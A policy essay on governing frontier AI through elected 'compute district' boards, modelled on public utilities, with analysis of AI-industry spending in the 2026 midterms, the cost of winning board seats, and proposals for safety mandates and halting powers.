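No American electorate would match the people affected by frontier AI. Developers around the world use Hugging Face. According to a Scripps News headline in early November, websites shut down globally after an AI found a flaw affecting 70 percent of the internet. Even if that percentage is too high, people in many countries had to deal with the consequences. American voters would also collect the taxes, and perhaps dividends, while foreigners shared the risks without having a vote. The neighbors of Omaha's coal plant can vote, although they are outnumbered.

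Still, shareholders are a much narrower electorate than American voters. National governments already decide many things that affect foreigners, and a serious AI accident would probably harm Americans too, so American voters' self-interest would give other countries some protection. That protection would be weaker if voters mainly wanted American companies to beat China's, and elected directors might then take more risks than a cautious board of investors.

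### The missing safety regulator

When Sacramento's elected utility board ran a reactor in the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised it and could have shut it down. Some states also elect utility commissioners, but they regulate prices and service, not reactor safety. Elected utility boards are therefore a precedent for public ownership under expert supervision, but they provide almost no evidence about whether voters would choose good safety regulators.

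A public data center would already have to follow building, environmental and grid rules, but the rules for what its customers train there are much less extensive. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026. No American agency licenses frontier models before their release.

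OpenAI therefore had to do its own assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, it determined that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A utility in the same position would write its own reactor standards, inspect its own reactor and issue itself a license.

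Outside reviewers can criticize these judgments but can't overrule them. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small, and its questions too crude, to show much about the level of risk. The criticism was useful, but Anthropic did not have to act on it.

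Supporters of elected directors could reply that this is why the public needs them now. Federal legislation will be difficult even with Democrats in control of Congress, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a president who hasn't threatened to veto them. Until Congress acts, publicly chosen directors could refuse to release a model that worried them. But they would be doing a safety regulator's job without its trained staff, while also being responsible for the company's finances. Utility directors have never had to combine these roles. Electing directors and creating an agency above them, as Abdul El-Sayed now proposes, would be much closer to how public power works.

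### Leaving for a competitor

Customers of a monopoly utility need a vote partly because they can't switch to another supplier. A compute district would have no monopoly. Most of its customers could rent chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it couldn't overcharge them for long, and strict conditions would cause some of them to leave. The district would have the most influence over researchers and small companies that depended on its subsidized prices, but they probably wouldn't train the most dangerous models.

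People who use chatbots can easily switch companies, which weakens the case for giving customers a vote. But the people who most need a vote may not be customers. For example, someone whose bank loses data to an AI-driven attack can't protect herself by switching chatbots.

Competition also limits what any one company's directors can do. A board that delays a model for six months may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. If the heads of rival companies can support a slowdown in principle, directors who don't answer to shareholders might find it easier to agree to carry one out. They would need legal permission to coordinate, and foreign developers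 could still ignore them.

Competition among AI companies has one advantage for voters. Sacramento's voters had only one reactor to judge, but people voting on AI governance could compare companies' incidents and test results if a common rule made every company report them in the same way.

### What AI money did in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light federal regulation of AI, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Its main opponent, Public First, which wants stricter regulation, says it spent more than $63 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Together they are about 3,900 times what the developer in Imperial Valley spent on Carlos Duran.

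Much of the money on both sides came from people who build frontier AI or invest in it. Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A company that pays to elect its own overseers has a conflict of interest even when its money supports tighter rules, as Anthropic's did.

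Other totals are lower because they cover less of the spending. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) reports that CNBC's review of federal filings up to October 20 found about $78.5 million in spending on federal candidates, 74 percent of it in primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that only 5 percent of the two biggest networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Primaries attract this kind of money because fewer people vote in them, and a stand-alone utility election would attract it for much the same reason.

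Donors also gave on their own account. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Some of this money probably went to Leading the Future, so adding the figures together would probably count it twice.

The spending had mixed results. An Anthropic-backed committee put about $15 million behind Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and he lost 39 to 35 percent. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won at least 41 of 48 races, but many had safe seats. The network also spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

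Voters were also increasingly hostile to the industry. In an exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear opposing voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. That may well be true of a senator, but a compute director whom most people have never heard of would have less to fear from voters and more from a well-funded opponent.

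### An illustration: a compute district with seven wards

Suppose a state creates a compute district with 5 million registered voters, divided equally among seven wards. Each ward elects one director from two candidates, and everyone who casts a ballot in a stand-alone election votes in the board race. The last two rows use the $33 a vote that the Imperial Valley developer spent.

| | Stand-alone election, 2% turnout | Shared ballot, 50% turnout, 25% roll-off |
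|---|---|---|
| Registered voters per ward | 714,286 | 714,286 |
| Ballots cast per ward | 14,286 | 357,143 |
| Votes in the board race | 14,286 | 267,857 |
| Votes needed to win | 7,144 | 133,929 |
| Cost of one seat | $236,000 | $4.4 million |
| Cost of four seats, a majority | $943,000 | $17.7 million |

Winning a seat takes about 19 times as many votes on the shared ballot as in the stand-alone election. In the stand-alone election, fewer than 29,000 people, or about 0.6 percent of registered voters, could choose a majority of the board. At $33 a vote, their support would cost about a ninth of what Leading the Future's arm spent against Bores. The assumed turnout of 2 percent is pessimistic, since turnout is higher even at SRP. But at 10 percent, a seat would still cost only about $1.2 million.

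The shared ballot makes control expensive, but some groups could still afford it. Four seats would cost $17.7 million, and Leading the Future's $54 million would cover that three times over. A company that expected to rent billions of dollars' worth of public chips might also consider $17.7 million a reasonable investment.

The $33 figure is a rough estimate, found by dividing the developer's $30,000 by the roughly 900 votes Duran had in the early count Suzuki reported. If his total grew in line with the rest of the county's, he finished with about 1,500 votes, which puts the cost closer to $20 a vote. His opponent won after raising only about $12 for each vote in the same early count. Many of Duran's supporters would have voted for him without the developer's money, and other voters may have opposed him because of it. A campaign in a ward of 714,000 voters would need more television and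 fewer signs, and its opponents would also spend money.

Actual spending on a similar office was lower than the table's figure for a shared ballot. Outside groups spent nearly $2 million on the 2026 race for two seats on Arizona's elected utility commission, according to KJZZ. Arizona has somewhat over 4 million registered voters, all of whom could vote for both seats.

A company also needs to change only enough votes to turn a loss into a win. If its candidate were five points behind, the company would need about 360 people to switch sides in the stand-alone election and about 6,700 on the shared ballot.

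### Design choices

Whoever creates a compute district should give every registered resident one vote from the beginning. SRP's landowners have kept acreage voting for more than a century, partly because the bodies elected that way would have to agree to any change. If lawmakers want to give extra votes to a group with more at stake, such as workers who may lose their jobs, the law should set a date when those extra votes end. Wards won't do much for people who live beside a noisy data center, as Omaha's coal plant shows. Pollution limits and a compensation fund would probably protect them better.

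The illustration supports holding the election in November of even-numbered years. The drawbacks, as Omaha shows, are blank ballots, uncontested seats and a board that may change hands because of national politics. Staggered terms would stop a company from buying a majority in one year, but they would also stop voters from replacing a bad one that quickly. Omaha's six-year terms are too long for AI, and four years with a right of recall would be a reasonable compromise.

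A few seats for experts would help, if they remained a minority. Experts who are independent of the industry would be hard to find. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free computing to run its tests, according to Scripps News. A ban on any connection with the industry, like the one Washington State imposed on the outside directors of its nuclear agency, might exclude nearly everyone who understands frontier models. The law could instead bar current employees, contractors and shareholders of AI companies. It should also end experts' terms automatically, because Central Basin's appointees appear to have stayed more than a year after theirs expired.

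The board would need its own staff, whom the chief executive could not hire or fire. Seattle stayed out of two disastrous nuclear plants because its council had an independent forecast, while SRP's directors had to work out the data centers' share of growth from two staff presentations. Checking an AI company's work would cost more than checking a utility's. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, according to the iXBT report. The typical elected power director earns $5,700 a year, which would cover less than two and a half days of that use. A board on a utility's budget couldn't repeat a small part of the company's tests, so the law should guarantee it money, computing time and unredacted records.

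A compute district's legal mandate has to mention safety. SRP's directors could not treat the risk of human extinction as a reason to refuse a data center, because Arizona law gives a power district a different job. In Omaha, the attorney general sued over whether directors may consider pollution when reducing it costs money. A compute district's law should let the board refuse or suspend a customer on safety grounds and specify the evidence it needs to do so. A district with commercial competitors has less need for a monopoly's strict duty to serve, but it should still have to explain each refusal in writing and allow an appeal. Otherwise, directors could punish customers for their politics.

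The power to halt is the most valuable power and the easiest to get wrong. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so it could have begun and ended between two monthly board meetings. Someone on duty must be able to stop a training run immediately, and the directors must then confirm or reverse the decision within days. Directors who backed a halt could expect some public support. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, while 32 percent wanted them to continue.

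A halt also has to prevent transfers to other operators. After Sacramento voters chose to close Rancho Seco, their utility spent the summer negotiating to sell the plant to a company that would have kept it running. Selling a reactor takes months and requires a federal license, but a company can copy a trained model to another firm's computers in hours.
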